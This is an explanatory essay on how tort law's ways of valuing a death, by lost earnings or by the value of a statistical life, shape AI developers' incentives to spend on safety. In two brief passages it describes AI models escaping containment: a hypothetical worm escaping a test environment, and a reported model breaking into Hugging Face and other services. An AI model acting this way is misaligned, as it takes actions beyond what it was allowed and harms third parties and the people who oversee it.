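# How damages valuation methods shape AI developers' incentives to invest in safety

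## How the prospect of damages gives a developer a reason to spend on safety

Tort law lets people who have suffered harm sue whoever caused it. Damages valuation is the part of tort law that turns an injury or a death into the sum of money a losing defendant has to pay. Courts can value a death in more than one way, and the methods produce very different sums. A company that expects to pay for deaths has a reason to prevent them, and the reason grows with the sum. This applies to AI developers as it does to carmakers. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) prefer regulation to lawsuits for governing the most advanced AI, but they see tort law as a stopgap while American regulation is thin and as a useful supplement afterwards.

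The two main kinds of damages are compensatory damages, which make good the claimant's loss, and punitive damages, which are added to punish the defendant or to deter. A crash in April 2019 led to both. The driver of a Tesla Model S had switched on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The verdict was under appeal in July 2026, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026).

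### Negligence and strict liability

Whether a developer owes damages depends first on the liability rule. Under negligence, the usual rule in American tort law, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) gives the example of a tiger owner, who in many jurisdictions is liable for any injury the animal causes, whatever precautions the owner took.

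Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which researchers at a company ask their new model to write a sophisticated computer worm to test its abilities. The worm escapes through a hole in the test environment and damages millions of machines. Under negligence, the machines' owners must show that the company's containment fell short of reasonable care. Under strict liability, they need only show that the worm came from the company and caused the damage.

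In 2026, OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards, and the model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several other services. OpenAI did not realise that it was responsible until nearly a week later. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) used this case to argue that advanced AI belongs in the same legal category as dynamite blasting and the handling of nuclear waste. American courts apply strict liability to these "ultrahazardous" activities because a serious risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro concedes that including AI would be a stretch, since courts have traditionally reserved the category for risks of physical harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are also slow to add new activities to it.

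Product liability, the law on defective goods, falls somewhere between the two rules. Lawyers call it strict, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a long drift towards negligence in claims about a product's design or warnings. The claimant then has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that an adequate warning was missing. American courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product, though in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports. The European Union has settled the question with a new directive that extends strict product liability to software and AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

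Politicians in the United States are now debating which liability rule to adopt. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) covered a Senate hearing at which Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that state tort law could already hold AI companies accountable, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, preferred liability for reckless design, which is harder to prove than negligence. Hawley then introduced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy that covers hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The most far-reaching proposal, the Future of Life Institute's model bill *Holding AI Companies Accountable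 for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, including any event that kills 100 or more people.

### The model of care

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard economic model of how these rules affect an injurer's behaviour. An injurer spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best outcome for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)·h.

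The injurer looks at its own costs. Write D for the damages and q for the chance of paying, meaning the share of the harms it causes for which it ends up paying damages. An AI developer in this position chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)·q·D.

The second term is the developer's expected liability, which is the probability of a harm times the chance that the developer has to pay for it times the amount paid. The model assumes the injurer is risk-neutral, so a 10% chance of owing $100,000 weighs the same as a certain bill of $10,000. In its simplest form, it also assumes that victims can do nothing to protect themselves, which seems about right for victims of an AI-assisted attack.

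*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example of an accident that causes harm of 100. The table below shows the figures from that example and adds a last column for an injurer who expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm (q·D = 25).

| Care | Cost of care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Total cost to an injurer who pays a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
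| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 3.75 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 5.5 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 8 |

Moderate care is best for society. Moving to high care would cost another 3 and reduce expected harm by only 2. An injurer who expects to pay for all of the harm faces the same totals as society, and so also picks moderate care. An injurer who expects to pay for a quarter of the harm does best by taking no care.

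When safety spending can vary by small amounts, the developer keeps spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected liability. The best level for society is where the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. These levels are the same only if q·D = h. If q·D is a quarter of h, the developer stops when one more dollar would still prevent four dollars of expected harm. If q·D is larger than h, it spends too much. Real precautions often come in fixed steps, so q·D can differ somewhat from h without changing the developer's choice. In the table, moderate care remains the injurer's cheapest choice for any q·D between 60 and 150.

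Suppose an AI developer's system carries a 1% chance each year of an incident that kills 1,000 people. A precaution, perhaps better screening of requests for help with dangerous biology, would halve that chance to 0.5% and so prevent five deaths a year on average. Suppose also that a court would award $1.5 million per death, an illustrative round number of the kind that results from counting the income a dead person would have earned. The incident would then cost the developer $1.5 billion, so its expected damages are $15 million a year without the precaution and $7.5 million with it. The prospect of damages therefore gives the developer a reason to spend up to $7.5 million a year on the precaution, but no more.

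All of this assumes that the developer pays for every harm. If it pays for only one in four, the saving falls to $1.9 million a year. A precaution that costs $5 million a year then loses the developer money, although it prevents as many deaths as before. A low q is quite plausible for AI. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never learn that AI played a part. In the Hugging Face breach, even the developer was unaware for days. One classic argument for punitive damages is that higher damages can make up for the harms the developer doesn't pay for.

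### Where the price of a death enters under negligence

The calculation so far applies to strict liability, under which the value placed on a death matters only in setting the award. Under negligence, that value also matters when the court decides whether the developer should have taken the precaution.

The best-known test for this comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge owner's duty to keep someone aboard in case the barge broke from its moorings. Judge Learned Hand considered the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Under his test, known as the Hand formula, liability depends on whether B < PL. If a precaution lowers a risk without removing it, P is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of the injury.

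If the precaution costs $10 million a year and each death is valued at $1.5 million, PL is 0.5% of $1.5 billion, or $7.5 million. The precaution costs more than that, so omitting it was reasonable, and the developer owes nothing for the 1,000 deaths. If each death is instead valued at $14 million, PL becomes $70 million and the same omission is negligent. That figure is also round and illustrative, but it is in line with the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to lower their risk of dying. A low value per death therefore reduces the damages a negligent developer owes, and it can eliminate them entirely if it is also used to decide whether the developer was negligent.

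Courts rarely have such figures. They judge reasonable care by precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry customs, as van der Merwe and colleagues describe, and the value of a life enters only implicitly. Some scholars dispute the formula as a definition of negligence. It also lets developers argue, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out, that the benefits of AI agents are so great that even large risks are small by comparison. That argument becomes harder to make as the value placed on a death rises. The paper also warns about developers who confidently forecast the benefits and then claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

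Negligence can give a developer enough reason to take a precaution when damages undervalue lives, even where strict liability would not. Suppose the court values a life at $14 million when judging the developer's conduct but awards only $1.5 million per death. A developer that skips the $10 million precaution is negligent and faces expected damages of $15 million a year (1% of $1.5 billion), so it saves money by taking the precaution and avoiding liability. Under strict liability with the same award, the precaution would reduce expected damages by only $7.5 million, and the developer would skip it. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, credits Robert Cooter with the point that damages below the full loss can be enough under negligence, because liability jumps from zero to the full amount as soon as care drops below the standard.

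The need to prove causation can weaken this incentive, a point Arlen traces to Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's negligence. The precaution in the example would have stopped only half of the incidents. If courts could tell which half, a negligent developer would owe damages only for those. Its expected bill would fall from $15 million to $7.5 million, and the precaution would no longer save it money. A low chance of having to pay damages also weakens the incentive. If q is one in four, the expected bill falls from $15 million to $3.75 million.

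### The risk that remains

With the precaution in place, there is a 0.5% chance each year of 1,000 deaths, or five expected deaths a year. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for these deaths because it took the care the court required. Under strict liability, it can expect to pay an average of $7.5 million a year if damages are $1.5 million per death, or $70 million a year if they are $14 million per death.

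That continuing charge affects decisions that a negligence standard hardly touches. One is how much of a risky activity to undertake, rather than how carefully to do it, a distinction that Shavell traces to his 1980 paper, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Under negligence, a careful injurer does too much of the activity because it pays for its care but not for the harm that care fails to prevent. For an AI developer, the activity might be the number of powerful models it trains, or how widely it releases them. Negligence also gives too little incentive to take precautions that a court would struggle to write into a standard, and Shavell names research and development as an example. This looks important for AI, where many of the safeguards that would help most do not exist yet. A court can hardly fault a developer for leaving out a technique that nobody has invented, but a developer that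 pays for the remaining risk has a reason to invent it.

Courts also need less information under strict liability, because they have to determine only the size of the harm. To apply negligence well, a court must know what care the developer took, what other precautions would have cost and how far they would have reduced the risk. The developer holds much of that information, which makes negligence hard for claimants to prove. As the Future of Life Institute puts it, "Victims can't prove what they can't see." Careful developers face uncertainty too. No body of case law yet establishes what reasonable care is for the developer of a general-purpose model, so even a careful one can't be sure it will owe nothing. In Shavell's account, the fear of being mistakenly found negligent can push injurers into taking too much care.

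The case for strict liability is less clear once the developer has customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and the firms that build products on it. Making the provider liable raises safety investment directly, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety costs. In one case, the provider recovers its liability through higher access fees, and investment does not change. In the standard model, the injurer cannot pass its liability on to anyone. Kahn adds that strict liability could hold back open-source AI.

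Under either rule, several things can weaken the incentive. The award may leave out much of what a death costs, some harms never lead to a payment, and a statute may cap the damages. The company may also not have the money. At $14 million per death, the incident in the example comes to $14 billion, and a developer has no financial reason to guard against the part of a bill that exceeds everything it owns. These shortfalls multiply together. If the award for a death is $1.5 million instead of $14 million, and the developer pays for one harm in four, then under strict liability the precaution that was worth $70 million a year to it is worth $1.9 million, before any cap or bankruptcy.

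## Valuing a death by lost earnings

The $1.5 million per death in the running example represents the lost-earnings measure, which values a death by the income the person would have earned or passed on to dependents. The measure comes from English law. In 1808 Lord Ellenborough declared in *Baker v. Bolton* that a civil court could not treat a death as an injury, and American courts repeated the rule in hundreds of decisions. In 1846 Parliament gave the dead person's immediate family a right to sue, and every American state adopted the Act in some form. The Act let juries award whatever they thought proportionate to the injury, but courts in both countries read it as covering only financial losses, as McClurg (1990) recounts in *It's a Wonderful Life*.

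### What survivors and estates can claim

A fatal accident in the United States can lead to two claims. A wrongful death claim compensates the survivors for their losses from the death. A survival claim is the suit the dead person could have brought if they had lived. It passes to the estate and covers losses between the injury and the death, such as medical bills and missed wages.

*Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2004) describes two measures that states use for the financial loss from the death itself. Most states count the loss to dependents, which is the support that family members would have received. A minority count the loss to the estate, which is roughly everything the person would have earned minus what they would have spent. The two can differ a lot. If a single woman with no dependents saves $20,000 a year, the loss to dependents is zero, but the loss to her estate is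 decades of savings.

Many states add money for losses that have no market price. By 1990, according to McClurg, most of them let survivors claim for lost companionship, and a growing minority let them claim for mental anguish. Most courts also award something for the pain the victim felt before dying. Courts usually award nothing for the hedonic loss, the dead person's own loss of the life they would have enjoyed. Posner and Sunstein found only five states that allowed damages for it in 2004 (Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico), and judges there usually left the amount to the jury without giving them a method for calculating it.

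New York has one of the narrowest statutes. Families there can claim lost support, lost household services, the guidance a parent would have given to young children, and funeral and medical expenses, but nothing for grief or companionship (Tenenbaum, *Grieving Families Act 2026*, 2026). In Florida, survivors can claim lost support and services, a spouse and young children can also claim for their own mental pain, and the estate can sometimes claim the savings the dead person would have built up (Florida Senate, *2025 Florida Statutes*, 2025).

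### The formula

To turn future income into one sum, an economist estimates what the person would have earned in each future year, allows for the chance that they would have died anyway, and discounts the result, because money received today can earn interest until the family needs it. Written out, the award is

V = Σ E(t) · (1 − c) · S(t) · [(1 + g) / (1 + r)]^t

where the sum runs over the years t = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the earnings would have stopped. E(t) is the yearly earnings at today's wages, c is the share the person would have spent on themselves, S(t) is the probability of surviving to year t, g is the yearly growth in wages after inflation, and r is the discount rate, also after inflation.

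Suppose a 40-year-old with a family earns $80,000 a year, would have worked until 67 and spends 30% of the income on personal needs. The family's share is then $56,000 a year. If wages grow by 1% a year, the yearly chance of dying from some other cause is 0.5% and the discount rate is 3%, the first year adds about $54,600 to the award and the twenty-seventh adds $28,800. The total is $1.09 million. Without the deduction for personal spending, it would be $1.56 million, close to the round figure in the running example.

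The table applies the same assumptions to a 15-year-old who would have had the same career from age 22, and ignores the cost of raising the child until then. The retired person is 75 and does household work worth $15,000 a year for a spouse. That work would have lasted at most ten years, with a 5% chance each year that death would have ended it sooner.

| Person | Award at a 3% discount rate | Award at a 7% discount rate |
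|---|---|---|
| 40-year-old earner | $1.09 million | $710,000 |
| 15-year-old (loss to the estate) | $1.27 million | $520,000 |
| 75-year-old with a spouse | $104,000 | $86,000 |

The discount rate matters most for the young because their earnings are furthest in the future. A dollar due in 50 years is worth 23 cents today at 3% and about 3 cents at 7%. The teenager's longer career makes up for the later start at 3% but not at 7%, where damages for the teenager's death are lower than for the 40-year-old's.

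Estimates for the American population show the same pattern. In *Estimated annual and lifetime labor productivity in the United States, 2016*, Grosse, Krueger and Pike added up the value of paid work and unpaid household work without deducting the person's own consumption. At a 3% discount rate and 1% wage growth, a newborn's lifetime work was worth about $1.5 million, a 30-year-old's remaining work $2.2 million and a 50-year-old's $1.2 million. At a 7% discount rate, the newborn's figure fell by four-fifths to $0.3 million, while the 50-year-old's fell only to about $0.85 million. No single discount rate is correct. Official rates for economic evaluations range from 1.5% to 5% across countries, according to *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, and American regulatory guidance has called for both 3% and 7%.

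Damages for the death of someone who works without pay are low because courts price that work at what it would cost to hire someone else. Grosse and colleagues valued it at the pay of personal care and service workers, who earned between $11 and $12 an hour in 2016. If only paid work is counted, the lifetime figure is $0.7 million for a newborn girl and $1.1 million for a newborn boy.

Damages are lowest for children in states that count only the loss to dependents, since children have none. Parents can claim the help and money the child would have given them, minus the cost of raising the child, which usually comes to less than zero. In 1973 a Nebraska court noted that, read literally, the rule would give the average child a negative value. The death of the 15-year-old in the table, for which an estate could recover up to $1.27 million, could therefore bring little more than funeral costs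 in New York. A drunk driver killed Alisa McMorris's 12-year-old son while he was walking with his Scout troop. She said that in the state's eyes his life "holds no value", The Suffolk Times reported in *Disappointment follows Gov. Hochul's third veto of Grieving Families Act* (2025).

### What juries award

Actual awards follow the formula only loosely. Juries have wide discretion, and some courts use fictions to reach a reasonable sum, such as placing a high value on a child's household chores. Posner and Sunstein looked at two collections of cases, the more reliable of which covered the 75 largest American counties in 2001. The mean award for a death there was about $3.8 million, but the median was only $961,000. Awards ranged from $705 to $120 million.

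The other collection came from a commercial database that does not disclose how it selects cases. Posner and Sunstein tried to exclude punitive damages, medical costs and the victim's own suffering, and found a mean award of $3.1 million and a median of $1.1 million. The individual awards are hard to reconcile. A New York case awarded $10,000 for the death of a 77-year-old in a collision between a train and a car, while a Washington, D.C., case awarded $1.75 million for the death of an 81-year-old in a car accident.

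A risk-neutral developer's incentive to prevent deaths depends on the mean award, which includes rare enormous verdicts, although a family deciding whether to sue might look at the median. In the running example, the precaution costs $10 million and prevents five expected deaths a year. Under strict liability, it would save the developer $4.8 million a year at the median award and $19 million at the mean, so the developer would buy it only at the mean award. Much of the incentive therefore comes from the few extreme verdicts that make the system look arbitrary.

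But plaintiffs tend to collect less than those verdicts award. Posner and Sunstein cite a study by Ivy Broder in which plaintiffs who won million-dollar verdicts received about 57% of the money. If every award shrank to 57%, the precaution would save about $11 million a year, just enough to cover its cost.

These figures are also old. American consumer prices have risen by more than 80% since 2001, so the median would be about $1.7 million today if awards had merely kept up with inflation. The illustrative $1.5 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the median award, but probably too low for the mean.

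### The September 11 fund

In September 2001, Congress set up a fund for the families of people killed in the September 11 attacks, and its administrators applied the lost-earnings measure without a jury. They estimated each victim's lost wages up to retirement, subtracted what the victim would have consumed, and added $250,000 for the victim and $100,000 for a surviving spouse and for each child. For the 40-year-old in the table, with a spouse and two children, the award would be about $1.64 million before deductions for life insurance and similar payments.

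The fund compensated 2,878 families, about 97% of those eligible. Awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million and averaged about $2.1 million. The median, about $1.7 million, was well above the median in the tort cases, which Posner and Sunstein attribute to inflation and the victims' high incomes. The mean was lower than in the tort cases because the fund made no extreme awards. The standard deviation of its awards was $1.4 million, compared with $11.7 million for the county court cases. Since the fund also based its payments on earnings, much of the unpredictability of tort awards seems to come from the way juries set them.

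### Products with teenage users

Valuing a death by lost earnings can give a developer less financial reason to protect teenagers than working adults. Suppose a chatbot safety feature would prevent one death a year, and the developer is strictly liable in New York and always has to pay. If the users at risk are 40-year-olds like the one in the table, the feature saves the developer about $1.1 million a year. If they are 15, it saves little beyond funeral costs and any claim for suffering before death. A court that used the same low figure in the Hand formula would also rarely find the developer negligent for leaving the feature out.

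In other states, damages for the parents' grief can change this completely. Florida lets each parent of a dead minor claim for mental pain and suffering, and counts anyone under 25 as a minor for this purpose. Naibel Benavides Leon, killed in the Tesla crash near Miami, was 22. Unless she left a spouse or children, her estate could not claim her future savings under the statute, so compensation for her death would have depended mainly on her parents' suffering and little on her expected earnings. *Garcia v. Character.AI* also arose in Florida and concerns a 14-year-old.

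Jury awards for children's deaths can be large. In Posner and Sunstein's commercial database, the median award was $1 million for minors and $1.5 million for adults, but the mean was higher for minors, at $3.7 million against $2.8 million. They suspect that juries usually value children less but that a child's death is more likely to provoke outrage and an extreme award. A risk-neutral developer would base its decisions on the mean, so where juries can compensate grief, it may expect to pay at least as much for a teenage user's death as for an adult's. This conclusion is tentative because the database is not a random sample and some of its awards may contain a punitive element.

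### Changes in the statutes

New York's legislature has repeatedly tried to change the state's rule. The Grieving Families Act would let survivors claim for grief and lost companionship, extend the right to claim to people who had acted as parents, and give families three years to sue instead of two. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed versions of it in January 2023 and in December of 2023, 2024 and 2025. *Open Bar* (2026), published by MLMIC, a malpractice insurer that lobbied against the bill, reports that neither house voted on the 2026 version.

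Hochul criticizes the existing rule but objects to the cost of changing it. In the second veto message, the governor wrote that valuing a life by potential earnings "is unfair and often reinforces historic inequities", according to WRVO (2023). The National Law Review's *New York’s Governor Vetoes Expansion of Wrongful Death Damages* reports that opponents of the first bill predicted that premiums for hospitals and doctors would rise by 40% and that insurers would have to set aside another $6 billion. Those estimates come from the groups that would pay. Even if they are right, a large rise in premiums would not show that the new damages were too high, because some rise is expected when the people who cause deaths start paying for losses that families used to bear.

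Deaths can now cost defendants less in California because a temporary law expired at the end of 2025. For suits filed between 2022 and 2025, the law let estates claim for the pain a victim suffered before dying. Estates that sue now can recover only economic losses, plus punitive damages in limited circumstances, according to DLA Piper (2026). By 2020, only five states barred claims for pain before death, as Goodman (2025) notes in *Potential Expansion of Right to Sue to Recover Certain Personal Injury Damages*. Someone badly injured by a product in California can sue for months of pain, but if they die before the case is over, their estate can't recover for it. The survivors keep their own wrongful death claim.

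### Deaths outside the United States

England still uses a version of its 1846 scheme. Under the Fatal Accidents Act 1976, dependants can claim the support they have lost, and a partner or the parents of an unmarried minor can claim a fixed sum for bereavement, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020. Dependants in Germany can also claim lost maintenance under the Civil Code, and close relatives have been able to claim for grief since 2017. The estate cannot claim for the loss of life itself in either country. This matters to developers that sell worldwide, because American courts often defer to local law when someone dies abroad. Posner and Sunstein note that American tort law implicitly values foreign victims less as a result, unless they die in the United States.

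### Compensation and deterrence

The argument for the lost-earnings measure is that damages should meet survivors' needs, since no payment can help the person who died. A family that loses a wage has to replace it, and pay records can show roughly how much that will take. Posner and Sunstein, who want to change the rule, concede that it is correct "from a strictly compensatory perspective". They also cite Shavell's argument that damages for pain and suffering make poor insurance, because suffering does not generally make an extra dollar more useful to the person suffering. Customers pay for these damages through higher prices, so they would be buying insurance that many of them might not choose.

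Lost income can be inaccurate even as a measure of what survivors need. Posner and Sunstein imagine a household in which a wife earns $50,000 and her husband looks after the home. After her death he takes a job that pays $30,000. He loses his share of her income, but he keeps all of his own and has less housework. His financial loss could be $20,000 a year or less. It would be smaller still if she had spent most of her salary on herself, and larger if she had done much of the cooking. They think the true loss of support may often be only thousands or tens of thousands of dollars per death, far less than the usual formula gives. Grief would then make up much more of the survivors' loss than money, and they suggest $500,000 as a rough starting point for valuing that grief.

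A strictly liable developer that pays only for lost earnings has too little reason to prevent a death, because it does not pay for most of the harm, which falls on the person who dies. Posner and Sunstein consider a victim who has no income, family or friends and dies instantly. Most courts would have to award nothing beyond funeral costs. A company that endangered only such people would have no reason to spend money protecting them, though they would surely have paid something to be safer. McClurg quotes William Landes and Richard Posner, who found the rule "very peculiar" because it implies that people get nothing out of being alive.

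The shortfall also varies from victim to victim. The family of a highly paid lawyer can recover more than the family of a minimum-wage worker, so a company can reduce its expected liability by shifting a danger from high earners to low earners, without preventing any deaths. Under this formula alone, a developer would face lower expected damages if it tested a risky product on students or retired people rather than on well-paid parents. An accident that struck people at random would even out these differences, but the average award would still leave out what the victims themselves had lost. When Posner and Sunstein wrote, most federal agencies valued a statistical life at between $5 million and $6.5 million, at least five times the median award in the county courts.

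## Valuing a death by the value of a statistical life

The federal agencies that valued lives at $5 million or more in 2004 were using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists infer from what people pay, or must be paid, for a small change in their risk of dying. Suppose workers will accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year if a job pays $600 more. Ten thousand such workers receive an extra $6 million a year between them, and on average one of them dies. The VSL is therefore

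extra pay ÷ extra risk of death = $600 ÷ (1/10,000) = $6 million.

The same calculation works for money people spend on safety. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Nobody in either group has put a price on their own certain death, and EPA has proposed renaming the measure because the current name suggests otherwise.

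A worker's VSL can be far more than the worker will ever earn. *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life* (Viscusi 2000) gives the example of a worker who earns $30,000 a year and gives up $2,000 of it to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. That choice is affordable and not obviously irrational, and it implies a VSL of $20 million. Viscusi uses the example to answer the common objection that no ordinary worker could pay $6 million.

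Economists can also derive the VSL from a model of one person's choices. Let w be the person's wealth, u(w) their wellbeing if they live, and v(w) the value they place on leaving that wealth to others if they die. When the risk is small,

VSL ≈ [u(w) − v(w)] / u′(w).

The numerator is what the person would lose by dying. The denominator, u′(w), is the wellbeing that one more dollar brings while they are alive, and dividing by it turns the loss into dollars. The VSL therefore includes the hedonic loss, which most courts leave out. The VSL also rises with wealth, partly because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person.

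### Wage studies and surveys

Most estimates come from the labour market. Researchers match workers' pay with death rates in their occupations or industries, and estimate how much more dangerous jobs pay after adjusting for education, experience and other differences. A smaller group of studies uses purchases of products such as smoke alarms, and another uses surveys of what people would pay for a lower risk. The EPA's standard figure comes from 26 studies, of which 21 use wages and five use surveys.

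The early estimates varied widely. Frankel and Linke (1991), in *The Value of Life and Hedonic Damages*, compared 21 studies whose midpoint estimates ran from $460,000 to $11.7 million in 1986 dollars, with a median of $2.9 million. All the studies of consumer purchases produced estimates below $1 million. Viscusi expects estimates to vary because different groups of workers feel differently about risk. Frankel and Linke doubted this could explain the spread, since many of the samples came from similar parts of the population. They were also unconvinced by an attempt to narrow the range by excluding weak studies and adjusting others, because nearly every study had flaws and they suspected another reviewer would have excluded different studies.

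Some of the known biases push wage estimates up and others push them down. Workers may misjudge small risks, and an industry's average death rate can differ greatly from the risk of a particular job. Dangerous jobs are often unpleasant in other ways, so part of the extra pay may be for noise or dirt. On the other hand, people who take dangerous jobs probably mind danger less than most, and workers with skills that researchers can't observe may get jobs that are both safer and better paid. Surveys avoid these problems, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and they often offer about as much for a small reduction in risk as for a larger one. Journals also prefer clear positive results, which raises the average published estimate.

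Most of the evidence on the value of a statistical life concerns risks that people accepted for money. Posner and Sunstein quote a discussion of arsenic in drinking water in which the EPA suggested that people might pay more to avoid a risk imposed on them than one they chose. If so, wage studies understate what the victims of an AI-assisted attack would have paid to be safer. The EPA said the evidence was too limited to support an adjustment.

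### The figures that American agencies use

American regulators adopted the VSL after a dispute in 1982 over a rule on warning workers about hazardous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had used medical costs and lost earnings to value the deaths the rule would prevent, and the White House budget office objected that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits. Viscusi redid the analysis with a VSL, which made the estimated benefits about ten times larger. The government issued the rule the day after his report reached the White House.

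The illustrative $14 million in the running example is close to the figures two federal departments currently use. The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) that took effect on 20 March 2026. DOT's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the increase reflects inflation and higher incomes. The Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, according to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026). The EPA still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which inflation alone would raise to about $12 million in 2025.

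In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two of the deadliest air pollutants. It announced the change in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, arguing that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" (EPA, 2026). Joselow (2026), in *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution*, reported that the agency plans to do the same when it sets pollution limits for industry generally. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, objects that leaving out an uncertain benefit encourages people to treat it as zero. For one existing standard on fine particles, the EPA had estimated benefits of more than $22 billion in 2032 and costs of about $590 million, so the benefits could be far smaller and still exceed the costs.

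The EPA's decision is only weak evidence against the VSL. Most of the uncertainties the EPA lists concern how emissions spread and affect health, although it also mentions the valuation of deaths. Its general guidance on the VSL remains in place.

In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the VSL for people under 18, to $26 million, as an alternative calculation in its analyses. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one figure for all ages (Federal Register, 2026). The evidence for doubling came from only a few surveys, of groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando, which asked about deaths from illness, not from consumer products. The Commission also thought it arbitrary to halve the value of protecting someone on their eighteenth birthday.

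Even without doubling, a uniform VSL gives very different values for young and old victims than the lost-earnings measure does. The 15-year-old, the 40-year-old earner and the 75-year-old in the earlier table would each be valued at about $14 million.

Some analysts prefer to value each year of life a victim loses. Kearsley gives $611,000 per year at a 3% discount rate. At current life expectancies, that comes to roughly $17 million for the 15-year-old and $6 million for the 75-year-old. In 2003, the EPA caused an outcry by applying a "senior discount" to people over 65, and agencies have since been wary of assigning lower values to older people's lives.

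### The running example at $14 million per death

The precaution in the running example costs $10 million a year and prevents five expected deaths. The table shows how much it saves a strictly liable developer in damages, using the two illustrative values and the ends of the Health and Human Services range. The last column assumes that the developer pays for one harm in four.

| Damages per death | Yearly saving if the developer always pays | Yearly saving if q is one in four |
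|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million (illustrative lost earnings) | $7.5 million | $1.9 million |
| $6.6 million (low official VSL) | $33 million | $8.3 million |
| $14 million (illustrative VSL) | $70 million | $17.5 million |
| $21.5 million (high official VSL) | $107.5 million | $26.9 million |

At $14 million per death, the precaution saves the developer about nine times as much as it would under the lost-earnings figure. The developer would buy the precaution even if it had to pay for only one harm in four. If the developer always pays, any value above $2 million per death justifies the $10 million cost, so the wide range of VSL estimates doesn't affect the decision. If q is one in four, the value has to exceed $8 million, and the low official estimate is too low to justify the precaution.

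Viscusi thinks tort cases should use the VSL mainly in the Hand formula, to judge whether a company was negligent. The precaution in the example costs $2 million per life saved, which is less than every official VSL, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent under that test.

A developer that made this calculation in writing might face larger punitive damages. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because a General Motors engineer had weighed the cost of preventing fire deaths against a dollar value for each life. Viscusi tested this reaction by giving hypothetical cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Some read about a company that had valued lives too low, at a figure like $200,000, and others about a company that had used the government's own method and a value of $3 million. People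 who read about the second company were somewhat more likely to award punitive damages, and they awarded more, apparently because the larger number became a starting point for the award. If real juries behave this way, the VSL encourages developers to take precautions but discourages them from recording how they chose them.

### The conflict between insurance and deterrence

If a delivery robot wrecks a $20,000 car, a payment of $20,000 lets the owner replace it and gives the robot's maker the right incentive to avoid wrecking cars. No single payment serves both purposes for a death, because the amount that gives a company the right incentive to prevent one is much larger than the amount most people would want their families to receive.

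The model of the VSL shows why. Someone who can buy life insurance at a fair price will keep buying it until an extra dollar for their family is worth as much to them as an extra dollar to spend while alive. If I is the payout, that point comes where

v′(w + I) = u′(w).

This condition compares the value of an extra dollar in the two cases. The loss from dying, u(w) − v(w), makes the VSL large but does not appear in the condition. A person with no dependents may want no life insurance but still pay a lot for a safer car.

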